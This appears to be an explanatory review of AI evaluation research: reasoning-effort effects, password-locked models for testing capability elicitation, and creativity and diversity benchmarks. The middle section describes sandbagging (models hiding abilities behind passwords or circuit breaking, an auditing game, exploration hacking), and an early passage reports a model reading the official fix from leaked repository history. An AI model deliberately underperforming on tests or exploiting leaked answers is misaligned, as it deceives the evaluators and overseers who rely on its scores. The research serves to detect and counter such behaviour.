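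But models also failed some tasks at higher effort that they had solved at lower effort. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high. At extra-high, it failed eight tasks it had solved at high effort and solved five it had failed. Since each model tried each task only once per setting, this could easily be chance. If a model has a 50 percent chance of solving a task at either setting, it has a 25 percent chance of solving it at the lower setting and failing it at the higher one.

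Sun and colleagues checked a separate set of 113 software tasks with four runs at each setting, and counted a task as lost only if all four higher-effort runs failed. When Claude Sonnet 5 went from high to extra-high effort, it lost 12 tasks and gained 7. This isn't good evidence that the extra effort hurt performance. If a task has a 30 percent success rate at both settings, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one of the four high-effort runs succeeds and all four extra-high-effort runs fail. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 7, in either direction, would happen by chance about 36 percent of the time. Sun and colleagues accept that the losses occurred about as often as chance would predict, and call them "observed reversals" instead of declines in ability.

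There is better evidence that effort changes how models approach a task. The original test environment for SWE-Bench Pro can include the project's later history, which contains the official repair. GPT-5.6-sol read that repair on 15.9 percent of tasks at low effort and 75.0 percent at extra-high, and its score rose from 61.4 to 77.3 percent. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the apparent benefit of extra effort disappeared, and the model scored 59.1 percent at both settings. This sample had only 44 tasks. At their highest settings, all eight models scored 11 to 30 points lower in the corrected environment than in the original.

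Models at higher effort also checked their work more, though the checks didn't always match what the test required. In one task, GLM-5.2 had to remove sensitive information from a software project, and its lower-effort attempt passed. At maximum effort, it made more checks but also rewrote the project's history, deleting a record that the test required.

Extra effort can also cause a model to fail when there is a time limit. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 on 25 difficult software tasks. All six attempts that ran out of time, and all four that submitted no changes, were at high or extra-high effort. These failures reflect the time limit as well as the model. The results also varied from run to run. When the researchers reran ten tasks that had succeeded at one setting and failed at another, six succeeded at both.

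More effort can't raise scores on tasks so easy that the model already earns full marks. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports full marks at five effort settings on two software tasks, although on one of them the highest setting cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest. One task was initially graded as 29 of 31 operations correct, but the researchers found that both failures were mistakes in their own grader.

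Sun and colleagues suggest starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only if an external check finds a failure. On Terminal-Bench, this raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate from 83.0 to 88.6 percent and cut costs by 17 percent compared with always using the highest tested setting. The comparison favors their method because only their method gets a second attempt. On the 113 software tasks, they allowed every strategy a second attempt after a failure. Starting at low effort and retrying at extra-high solved 76.8 percent of these tasks at an average cost of $3.80, while using extra-high for both attempts solved 79.9 percent at an average of $6.04.

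The method also needs a reliable check. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* simulated a rule that raised the effort when there was evidence of trouble, but the rule didn't improve the balance between cost and success. It raised the effort on 64 to 68 percent of tasks, although at low effort Sonnet 5 had failed only 52 percent of them and Opus 5 only 36 percent. Some tasks were therefore attempted again after the model had already solved them.

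## Testing elicitation methods on models with hidden abilities

Better prompts, more samples and larger budgets can all raise a model's score. But testers can't tell from a higher score how much ability they are still missing, because nobody knows the best an ordinary model can do. To have a known level to compare against, researchers train a model to do a task well only when the prompt contains a password. They then try to recover the good performance without the password, and how much they recover shows how well the elicitation method works.

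### Locking an ability behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. For each problem, they collected a good answer from a strong model and a poor answer from a much weaker one. They trained a copy of the strong model to give the good answer when the password surrounded the problem, and the poor answer otherwise. For programming, the strong model was a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters and the weak one had 1 billion. The password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Four fifths of the poor answers followed a wrong password, such as a string of chess moves, so that unexpected text alone wouldn't unlock the model.

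The main tasks were writing programs, solving competition mathematics, answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and explaining the mistake in a faulty program. Greenblatt and colleagues then *fine-tuned* (further trained) the locked models on a small set of examples that did not include the password.

On the three tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise. Fine-tuning on one area of mathematics also unlocked the others, usually even when each area had its own password.

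The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from the weaker Llama 7B, the locked model outperformed Llama 7B but often scored far lower than it did with the password, no matter how many demonstrations it got. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills by fine-tuning it on an earlier Claude's answers. A low score after such training is weaker evidence that the skills are absent.

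If nobody can write good answers but a program can recognise them, reinforcement learning can replace demonstrations. In one version, the researchers had the locked model write 640 answers, trained it on 64 of the best, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes. It worked much less well in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model so weak that almost none of its answers were right. That left too few correct answers to reinforce, as happens with base models that almost never solve a problem.

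### A harder lock

An ordinary password lock might be unrealistically easy to remove, so in *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) added a second stage of training called *circuit breaking*. It changes the model's hidden states whenever the password is missing, so that the lock affects the model's internal computation as well as its answers.

Hofstätter and colleagues compared prompting and fine-tuning with *activation steering*, in which the tester adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's hidden states to push it towards a behavior. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both the ordinary and the circuit-broken models, while steering failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model. Combining methods seemed to help. The researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever the tester has the access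 to do it.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested more methods on the same two kinds of lock, using a base version of a Mistral model and a version trained to follow instructions. With a *prefilled answer*, the tester writes the opening words of the model's reply, committing it to answer correctly, and the model continues from there. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions the models answered correctly without the password.

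| Method | Password lock, base | Password lock, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Random noise added to the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
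| Training selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

On the circuit-broken instruct model, neither prompting method clearly beat the 25 percent expected from guessing. Prompting can evidently recover an ability from some circuit-broken models but not others.

Ordinary fine-tuning also did worse than prompting on both password-locked models, contrary to what Hofstätter and colleagues recommend. This may be because Niyigaba and colleagues used only four examples in their main fine-tuning experiments, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues had needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. Scores also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points when Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of the password-locked base model five times. A tester who fine-tuned once on a few examples could easily and wrongly conclude that the model lacked the ability.

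The last row is Niyigaba and colleagues' own method, which modifies *attention heads*, the parts of a network that move information between positions in the text. They measured how closely the heads' activity varied together when a model was answering well and when it was underperforming. They then trained small adjustments to the heads whose links to related heads had weakened most.

### Why a small change can be enough

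Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, looked for the lock inside three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They propose that early layers of a locked model write a signal to underperform along a single direction in the hidden states, and that a later layer reads this signal when it settles the answer. To find the direction, they took the difference between the model's average hidden state when it was answering well and when it was locked. They then ran the locked model and reset its value along that direction to the normal level, at one layer only. They measured the result as

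recovery = (accuracy after the edit − locked accuracy) / (unlocked accuracy − locked accuracy)

The locks were made by instruction, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or circuit breaking. In models other than the circuit-broken ones, the edit recovered at least 70 percent of the lost accuracy in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96 percent. The choice of layer matters because later layers write the signal again if the edit comes too early, and the answer is already settled if it comes too late. When so much of a lock depends on one number, fine-tuning needs to change very little to remove it.

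The same edit recovered about 2 percent in circuit-broken models, where every layer in a wide band rewrites the whole hidden state. But replaying the internal record of the password at every layer unlocked them fully. A wrong password in the same format worked about as well as the right one, probably because these models, unlike Greenblatt and colleagues', had never been trained on wrong passwords. Both methods need an example of the unlocked behavior, so they are more useful for studying how locks work than for testing a model without its password.

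Niyigaba and colleagues found further evidence that the ability survives intact. They told a Mistral model to underperform on MMLU, and it scored about 24 percent. When they set the output of a small share of selected attention heads to zero, the score rose to 53 percent. Zeroing randomly chosen heads instead gave a score of about 22 percent. Zeroing heads can't add facts to a model, so it must already have had the knowledge behind the extra correct answers.

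### Recovering an ability or teaching it

Fine-tuning, unlike switching off heads, could be teaching the model something new. One way to tell is to measure how much the model had to learn. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define a measure for this:

EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L)

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on training example i just before it learns from that example, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Measured in bits, the loss is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives the correct answer. Suppose a model starts by giving each of four options a probability of 25 percent, which is a loss of 2 bits, and finishes with a loss of 0.5 bits. If the loss falls to 0.5 right after the first example, the EDL is 1.5 bits. If it falls steadily over a thousand examples, the EDL is about 750 bits, although the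 scores before and after training are the same in both cases.

*Bits That Count* (2026) applied this measure to several model families and reported that recovering an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a similar level. Its controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) limited the number of parameters that training could change. Adjusting 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

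But fast learning doesn't prove that the ability was already there. Donoway and colleagues show that a single example can sometimes be enough to identify the rule for a whole task, and that learning the answer format can by itself produce an early gain. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found an extreme case in tic-tac-toe, where most of their models scored close to 100 percent after training on one successful game. The opponent always responded the same way, so a model only had to repeat the moves it had seen.

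The tic-tac-toe test was part of a contest at AISI. One team made five models, two of which hid abilities, and another team tried to identify those two. Cedar imitated a much smaller model on almost everything unless it received a password. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, unless the description of its tools contained an unusual indentation.

Prompting mostly misled the investigators, because Cedar improved less with new prompts than some of the control models, which had no hidden abilities. Training on one correct answer to each test worked much better. It fully restored Cedar's performance, and an analysis after the contest found that it would have restored Oak's as well. But it also raised one control model's score on GPQA Diamond by 10 points. With training allowed, the investigators still classified only two of the five models correctly. Some of the control models' gains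 may have been luck, since the investigators kept whichever stage of training scored highest on the test itself.

Training on unrelated examples is a stricter check, because a model can't learn to break into computers from a chemistry answer. Training Cedar on one GPQA Diamond answer raised its score on the hacking challenges by 17 points. But a small control model gained 10 points on a reasoning test after training on a single programming example, so this kind of transfer also happens in models without a lock. Greenblatt and colleagues instead fine-tuned their locked models on the weak model's poor answers. Accuracy still rose slightly on two of the four tasks, which suggests that almost any further training can loosen a lock a little. The most convincing comparison is to give the same training to a similar model known to lack the ability, but such a model rarely exists when testing a real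 model.

A password gives testers a known level to reach, but the model's true ceiling may be higher. Oak's password raised its hacking score by 13 points, while training on one example raised it by about 35. The difference could be new learning or ability that the password hadn't brought out.

### When elicitation gives an upper bound

A successful test shows that a model can do at least that well, but someone deciding whether the model is safe to release needs a guarantee that it won't do better in use than in the test. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out the conditions for such a guarantee.

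The guarantee holds only if the testers are at least as skilled and well resourced as anyone who might misuse the model. It also lapses when someone publishes a better scaffold or training method, so developers have to repeat the test as methods improve.

The other conditions concern the model, which might perform better in use than in testing even if nobody modifies it. Fine-tuning can rule this out only if the model underperforms on the training tasks whenever it would underperform on the test tasks. Suppose a developer uses five dangerous tasks for training and five others for testing. If the model underperforms on only one task, and that task is in the test set, training won't correct the problem. This happened with Oak, whose hacking score didn't improve after training on other kinds of tasks. A model might also recognise that it didn't write the demonstrations, and learn to imitate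 them without changing how it behaves when it writes its own text.

Training must also penalise underperformance, which it can't do if the demonstrators are worse than the model or the graders can't recognise its best work. The Llama 7B demonstrations were worse than what the model could do, and human demonstrations will be too wherever models surpass people. Even a skilled person may demonstrate a method that doesn't suit a model. For example, Redwood Research notes that AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as people did on one set of research tasks.

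Finally, training can fail because the tester has too few examples, or because the model underperforms so rarely that training hardly affects it. In reinforcement learning, a model could also deliberately avoid trying good approaches, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. Redwood Research thinks people could often counter this by telling the model which approach to try. That depends on someone knowing a good approach, so it helps least on tasks where models are better than people.

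A developer who relies on prompting alone needs some other reason to think the model isn't hiding abilities. Redwood Research suggests looking for oddly uneven scores, such as failures on easy questions alongside success on hard ones. This method would not work on Cedar, whose scores and mistakes closely resembled those of the smaller model it imitated. However, Cedar's makers had trained it to imitate that model, and a model without such training might hide an ability less convincingly.

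### Deliberate underperformance and ordinary failure

Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test *sandbagging*. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* notes that most other concerns about misaligned AI instead involve models purposely doing well at a task. A model could sandbag because its developer wants to mislead auditors or because of its own learned objectives. Taylor and colleagues add that a failed attempt to remove dangerous knowledge could leave it hidden in the model, which would affect test results in much the same way.

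Niyigaba and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 experiment by Meinke and colleagues in which models deliberately underperformed in a controlled setting although nobody had explicitly told them to. But Niyigaba and colleagues, like Tan and colleagues (2026), worked with models that researchers had trained or told to underperform, and it isn't clear how far results from such models apply to others.

Greenblatt and colleagues caution that their results are less informative about ordinary elicitation failures than about sandbagging. A password-locked model follows a simple rule, while a natural failure may depend on the context in complicated ways. They had also trained their models to do the hidden task well, which may have made the ability unusually easy to bring out. To check whether it mattered that the lock was added late, they built very small models that learned it from the start of training.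 These needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards, but still only a small number.

Taylor and colleagues warn that real sandbagging could also be harder to remove, because a model that reasons about its situation might adapt to the tester's methods. But it might have to do some of that reasoning in writing, where a tester could read it. Cedar and Oak did not need to reason about when to underperform, because training had already built this in.

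Redwood Research argues that how a model hides an ability shouldn't matter much to fine-tuning, because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule to learn. The experiments partly support this. Activation steering and Tan and colleagues' single-layer edit failed on circuit-broken models, but Hofstätter and colleagues could still undo circuit breaking with fine-tuning. But Niyigaba and colleagues recovered little from their circuit-broken instruct model when they used few examples.

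An elicitation method that fails on a password-locked model has failed a fairly easy test, but one that succeeds may still miss abilities hidden in other ways. These experiments also can't test for abilities that nobody has yet brought out, because researchers can only hide an ability and check whether they have recovered it if they have already seen a model show it.

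## How prompting and sampling affect measured creativity

Unlike a password-locked model, a model that writes jokes or research ideas has no known best score to recover. Creativity tests are also unusual in that a model can do well on each answer and still do badly overall because it repeats itself. For example, if someone asks for a horse's name ten times and gets "Silvermist" every time, each answer is good, but they still have only one idea.

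### Quality, novelty and variety

Psychologists usually define creativity as producing ideas that are both new and useful. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses three dimensions for language models. *Quality* is how well an answer does its job, for example whether a program runs. *Novelty* is how far an answer departs from what people have already produced. *Diversity* is how much a model's valid answers differ from one another. A model that tells everyone the same highly original story has novelty but not diversity, while random words are novel and varied but useless.

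A tester can judge quality from one answer, and novelty too if there is something to compare it with, but measuring variety takes several answers. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that scoring outputs one at a time can't detect a loss of variety, because the repeated outputs are themselves good. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 67 benchmark papers and found that over 90 percent judged models on a single or best answer.

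The Divergent Association Task (DAT), a common creativity test, asks for ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible. The score is the average distance between all pairs of the nouns' *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent their meanings. The test doesn't measure repetition across answers, so a model that gives the same ten unrelated words every time gets the same high score. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) counted the words that six models from three families produced on the DAT. On average, a model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5 percent of its output, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the 30 most common words in every family.

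### Two benchmarks

*NoveltyBench* has 1,100 requests that different people would answer differently, such as naming a capital city in Africa or recommending a car. Most come from real conversations with ChatGPT. Twenty models answered each request ten times at temperature 1, and a small trained classifier then grouped answers that a user would consider equivalent. Two stories with the same plot and different character names count as one. The *distinct* score is the number of groups among the ten answers. The *utility* score also takes quality into account:

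utility = (1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ) × Σᵢ pⁱ⁻¹ nᵢ uᵢ

Here k is the number of answers, uᵢ is the quality of answer i on a scale from 1 to 10, and nᵢ is 1 if the answer is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. The chance that the user asks for another answer is p, which the benchmark sets at 0.8. A model that gives the same quality-8 answer ten times gets a utility of about 1.8, while one that gives ten different quality-5 answers gets 5.

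| Model | Distinct answers out of ten | Utility out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 3.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.04 | 2.67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.76 | 2.36 |

The smallest Llama model gave the most varied answers but had low utility, because many of its distinct answers were poor. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues conclude that larger models in a family are often less varied than smaller ones. This pattern is clear for Gemma, but GPT-4o was slightly more varied than GPT-4o-mini, and the largest Llama model was more varied than the 70-billion-parameter one. Small differences may also come from the classifier, whose labels matched human labels on 79 percent of test pairs according to the main text and 71 percent according to the appendix. All these models date from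 early 2025 or earlier.

Eight of the researchers also answered 100 of the requests, and as a group they gave more varied answers than most of the models. In all five published samples, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid as the best car to get in 2023, while the eight people named eight different cars. But the researchers note that each person would probably name the same car if asked again. The benchmark therefore compares one model with a group of people. That comparison is reasonable for a model that advises millions of people, but it doesn't show that the model is less inventive than an individual person.

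*CreativityPrism* combines eight existing tasks and 17 measures. The tasks include finding unusual uses for a bottle, writing stories, solving a mathematics problem in a new way, and writing a program without certain common features. Hou and colleagues rescaled every measure to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them. DeepSeek-V3 scored highest of the 17 models, at 0.695, and Qwen2.5-72B scored highest among those small enough for researchers to run themselves, at 0.549. Large models had a much smaller advantage on tests of divergent thinking such as the DAT, where Mistral-7B scored 0.679 and GPT-4.1-mini 0.697.

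The largest models also scored higher on variety than most of the small ones, which seems to contradict *NoveltyBench*. The results probably differ because several of the variety measures in *CreativityPrism*, including the DAT, compare items within a single response. A model can therefore score well on them with a varied list, even if it gives the next user nearly the same list.

Different measures of novelty hardly agreed with one another. Models that wrote more surprising stories tended to do slightly worse at finding unusual solutions to programming problems, with a correlation of −0.25. Hou and colleagues explain that novelty is always relative to something, which may be earlier texts, known solutions or common associations. A model's overall novelty score therefore depends a good deal on which tasks the benchmark includes.

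### Branwen's proposed tests

Gwern Branwen has complained that benchmarks score each output in isolation, so they never penalise repetition across outputs. *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* proposes more than twenty automatic tests to fix this. In the simplest test, a model lists arbitrary words, and the score depends on how many different words it produces and how soon it repeats one. In a version of the telephone game, a model expands a summary into a story, summarises the story, expands the new summary, and so on. The score is the number of rounds before two successive stories are the same. Another test gives a model a list of examples and asks for something as different from them as possible.

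Branwen gives no results for these tests, and some would be easy to game. A model that garbles its summaries would last a long time in the telephone game, and random text would score well on a test that rewards being different from a list of examples. Branwen adds a quality check to some of the tests, and most of the others would need one too. Branwen also suggests asking models for stories with no point, then having other models explain the moral. If the explanations agree, the story has a moral despite the instructions. This test is harder to game because it targets a specific habit that Branwen sees in ChatGPT.

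### Why the answers converge

*Mode collapse* is a model's tendency to give similar answers each time even when many different ones would work. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, show much less of it. Developers usually train a base model further, first on examples of good answers and then with *preference training*. In preference training, people choose between pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model rates highly.

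Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people's choices are a cause of the problem. Psychologists have found that people like what is familiar and easy to process, so raters may favor typical text even when it is no better. The researchers describe the reward for an answer y as

r(y) = true quality of y + α log π(y)

where π(y) is the probability that the base model gives to y, and α is the strength of the bias. With this reward, the best possible result of preference training is a model that gives y a probability proportional to

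π(y)^γ × exp(true quality of y / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

and β is how strongly training keeps the model close to the base model. For equally good answers, the second factor is the same, so only the first one matters. Suppose the base model tells one joke twice as often as another that is just as funny. If α is four times β, then γ is 5, and the trained model tells the first joke 2⁵, or 32, times as often. A bias that only breaks ties can therefore remove most of the variety.

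To check whether raters have this bias, Zhang, Yu and colleagues analyzed 6,874 pairs of answers that had received equal ratings for correctness. Raters found the more typical answer more helpful, and α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model used to measure typicality. This is good evidence that the bias exists in that dataset, although typical answers may also be clearer, which is a sensible reason to prefer them. The result doesn't show how much variety the bias removes, because the researchers measured typicality per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

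Preference training can't be the only cause of reduced variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that an embedding-based measure of variety was 62 percent lower in a model trained on examples of reasoning than in its base model. This stage normally comes before preference training. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training on examples can make a model either more or less varied than the people it imitates, depending on the model and the data. Yun, An and colleagues, in *The Price of Format*, also blame chat templates, the fixed markers that show a model where each speaker's turn begins.

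Developers can address mode collapse during training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that keep rare but good answers in the training data or directly reward novelty and surprise. Someone testing a finished model can usually change only the prompt and the sampling settings.

### Raising the temperature

Raising the temperature does not reliably restore variety. The models in *NoveltyBench* repeated themselves even at temperature 1, which is at least as high as most default settings, and Yun and colleagues found that the loss of variety persisted at high temperatures. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, lowering a base model's temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 reduced its variety by only 11 percent, far less than training did. The researchers also raised top-p from 0.7 to 0.95, which increases variety, so lowering the temperature alone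 would probably have reduced it somewhat more.

Higher temperatures also produce more nonsense, because they raise the probability of unlikely words, which include both original choices and mistakes. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives the right next token a probability of 95 percent, and 1,000 unsuitable tokens share the other 5 percent equally. At temperature 2, the unsuitable tokens would together have a probability of about 88 percent. A top-p limit can remove many of them, but it may also remove good but unusual choices.

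### Asking for different answers

Telling a model to be original has a modest effect. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues tried a system prompt that asked for a new answer for every user, and separately tried rewording the request each time. Neither increased variety much. Keeping the earlier answers in the conversation and asking for a different one worked much better. Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro then roughly matched the variety of the eight people. These models could evidently produce varied answers, which the standard test had not shown. But users who ask only once will still tend to get the same answer.

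Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose *verbalized sampling*, in which the user asks a model for several answers at once and a probability for each. A typical prompt asks for five short stories about a bear with their probabilities. To get less common stories, it may add that each probability should be below 0.10. The idea is that preference training makes a model give the most typical response to any request, so asking for one joke gets the most typical joke, whereas a varied set is the most typical response to a request for a range of jokes.

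In creative writing, this method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer at a time. It also raised human ratings by 25.7 percent and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. More capable models gained more. Ordinary prompts to name a US state mostly produced California and Texas, while the probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet wrote for the 50 states were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text.

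It is less clear whether asking for probabilities helps, since simply asking for a list also produces variety. Zhang, Yu and colleagues report that their method beat plain lists in creative writing, but *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent advantage on simple questions with many valid answers. Allowed up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8 percent of the valid ones when asked only for many answers and 87.2 percent when also asked for probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4 and 93.8 percent. These results may both be right, since listing facts is quite different from writing stories. A plain request for many answers is still the fairer baseline, and it provides much of the benefit.

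### Random material and constraints

A tester can also add something different to each prompt. Branwen suggests adding a random number, object or name, or shuffling a set of fragments and having the model choose some to build a story from. The change has to affect the content of the answer, which may be why rewording the request had so little effect in *NoveltyBench*.

The best measurement of this approach comes from *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which had six models write sets of 300 research proposals in each of four fields of computer science. It measured variety by the share of each proposal's content that no similar proposal in the set repeated, giving more weight to rarer content. When Qwen3.8-27B wrote about machine learning systems without further guidance, the share was 31.9 percent. It rose to 74.3 percent when the software assigned each proposal a topic, compared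 with 85.0 percent for papers by human researchers.

That is a very large improvement, but much of the variety comes from the list of topics. This doesn't matter to someone who just wants varied ideas. But for a tester who wants to know how varied the model's own ideas are, the list poses the same problem as a prompt that supplies part of the answer, and the tester should report the list with the result.

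### How much scores vary between runs

Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the creativity of large-language models peaked?*, gave 14 models the Divergent Association Task (DAT) 100 times each and compared the scores with those of 8,907 people. The average result was at the 60th percentile, but individual runs ranged from below the 1st percentile to above the 99th, and about a third scored below the human average. GPT-4.5 averaged the 75th percentile, with a standard deviation of 13 points, and scored below the human average in six of its 100 runs. Only Llama 3.3 scored above the human average in every run.

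Such large swings are compatible with mode collapse, because a model that keeps reusing a small set of words can still get different scores for different combinations of them. Percentiles also exaggerate the differences. GPT-4o's raw scores averaged 77 with a standard deviation of only about 3 points, but so many people score in that range that a few points can change the percentile a lot.

One run can therefore support almost any claim about whether a model beats people. Reporting the best of several runs is even more misleading, because each person took the test only once. A model that is as creative as the average person, and whose scores vary as much between runs as scores vary between people, has a 65 percent chance of reaching the top 10 percent at least once in ten runs. Averaging many runs avoids both problems. With 100 runs, the standard error of GPT-4.5's average is about 1.3 percentile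 points.

The models also scored higher when the prompt named the DAT, averaging the 60th percentile rather than the 53rd. Naming the test helped Claude 3.5 and Grok 2 a lot but made one small DeepSeek model worse. This sensitivity to the prompt weakens the suggestion in the paper's title that creativity has peaked. The main evidence for a peak is that GPT-4o scored lower on the DAT in 2025 than GPT-4 had in two studies from 2023, but these are different models, and differences in the prompts could explain part of the drop. Stronger models have since replaced all 14 that were tested.

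Haase and colleagues also used the Alternative Uses Task, which asks for unusual uses of everyday objects. All 14 models beat the average person, with average scores between the 66th and 78th percentiles. Asking for creative uses instead of practical ones raised the average from the 63rd to the 71st percentile. But only three of 1,061 responses (0.28 percent) reached the human top 10 percent. Studies in which models beat people can therefore be consistent with studies in which the best people beat models. The 0.28 percent figure is uncertain because the threshold for the top 10 percent depends on about 15 people in a comparison group of only 151.

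### Four thousand ideas, two hundred of them distinct

If most answers are ordinary and a few are excellent, it makes sense to generate thousands and keep the best. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, tried this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model generated 4,000 short ideas for each of seven topics in language model research. Each prompt included ten randomly chosen papers and the titles of all earlier ideas, with an instruction not to repeat them.

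Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas were distinct. Si and colleagues counted an idea as a duplicate if the similarity between its embedding and any earlier idea's was above 0.8, a threshold they chose by looking at examples. A higher threshold would have left more distinct ideas. The number of distinct ideas had almost stopped growing by the end, so generating another 4,000 would have added few more. Random papers and an explicit ban on repetition were not enough to keep the ideas varied.

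Selection was also a bottleneck, as it is when a scoring model has to choose among samples. A version of Claude ranked the ideas by comparing them in pairs. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, it had picked the accepted one 71.4 percent of the time. But its judgments of the quality of the ideas in this study agreed with those of human reviewers only 53.3 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. When one of the researchers chose from the same pool by hand, only 17 of the 49 choices matched the model's, and the average overall score was 5.34 out of 10, up from 4.85 for the model's choices.

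The study is best known for comparing these ideas with human ones. Forty-nine researchers each wrote an idea, and 79 reviewed human and AI ideas without knowing which were which. The AI ideas scored 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The two groups of ideas scored about the same for feasibility and expected effectiveness.

Researchers can do better than the ideas they submitted for this comparison. They spent an average of 5.5 hours on their ideas, 37 of the 49 came up with one on the spot, and on average they ranked their idea around the top 43 percent of their past ideas. The AI ideas were the top choices from thousands of candidates. The reviewers agreed with one another only 56.1 percent of the time, so the average scores are much more reliable than the scores of individual ideas.

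### What happened when people carried out the ideas

An idea that sounds original may not work. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, some written by people and some by a model. Reviewers then scored the finished projects. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the average changes from the ideas' original scores.

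| Score | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before researchers carried out the ideas, reviewers rated the AI ideas above the human ones on effectiveness, 6.00 to 4.83. Afterwards the AI ideas scored lower, 4.13 to 4.78, although this difference was not statistically significant when each idea counted once. Some of the AI ideas' 1.88-point drop may be regression towards the average. AI ideas in the first study had scored about 5.5 for expected effectiveness, so the ones that researchers carried out seem to have started with unusually high scores. That could explain perhaps half a point of the drop. The rest suggests that the reviewers had found AI proposals more convincing than they deserved.

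### Resemblance to published research

Carrying out research ideas is slow and expensive, so two 2026 studies compared AI ideas with published papers instead. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) started from 11,683 papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, the researchers identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it, gave models their titles and abstracts, and asked for a new idea. Another model then sorted the human and AI ideas by motivation and method.

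Between 47 and 64 percent of the nine models' ideas were attempts to link separate lines of work, compared with 12.1 percent of the human ideas. Between 22.5 and 38.7 percent of the models' ideas used synthesis as the main method, compared with 5.1 percent of the human ideas. Human researchers more often replaced one faulty part of an existing method or separated two things that others had confused.

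Turning on reasoning moved the ideas from Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash further from the human pattern, as did giving the models summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts. With reasoning, the share of ideas that linked separate work rose from 49.7 to 71.1 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 52.2 to 59.1 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Extra reasoning usually helps a model find a correct answer, but here it seems to have strengthened the models' tendency to link separate work.

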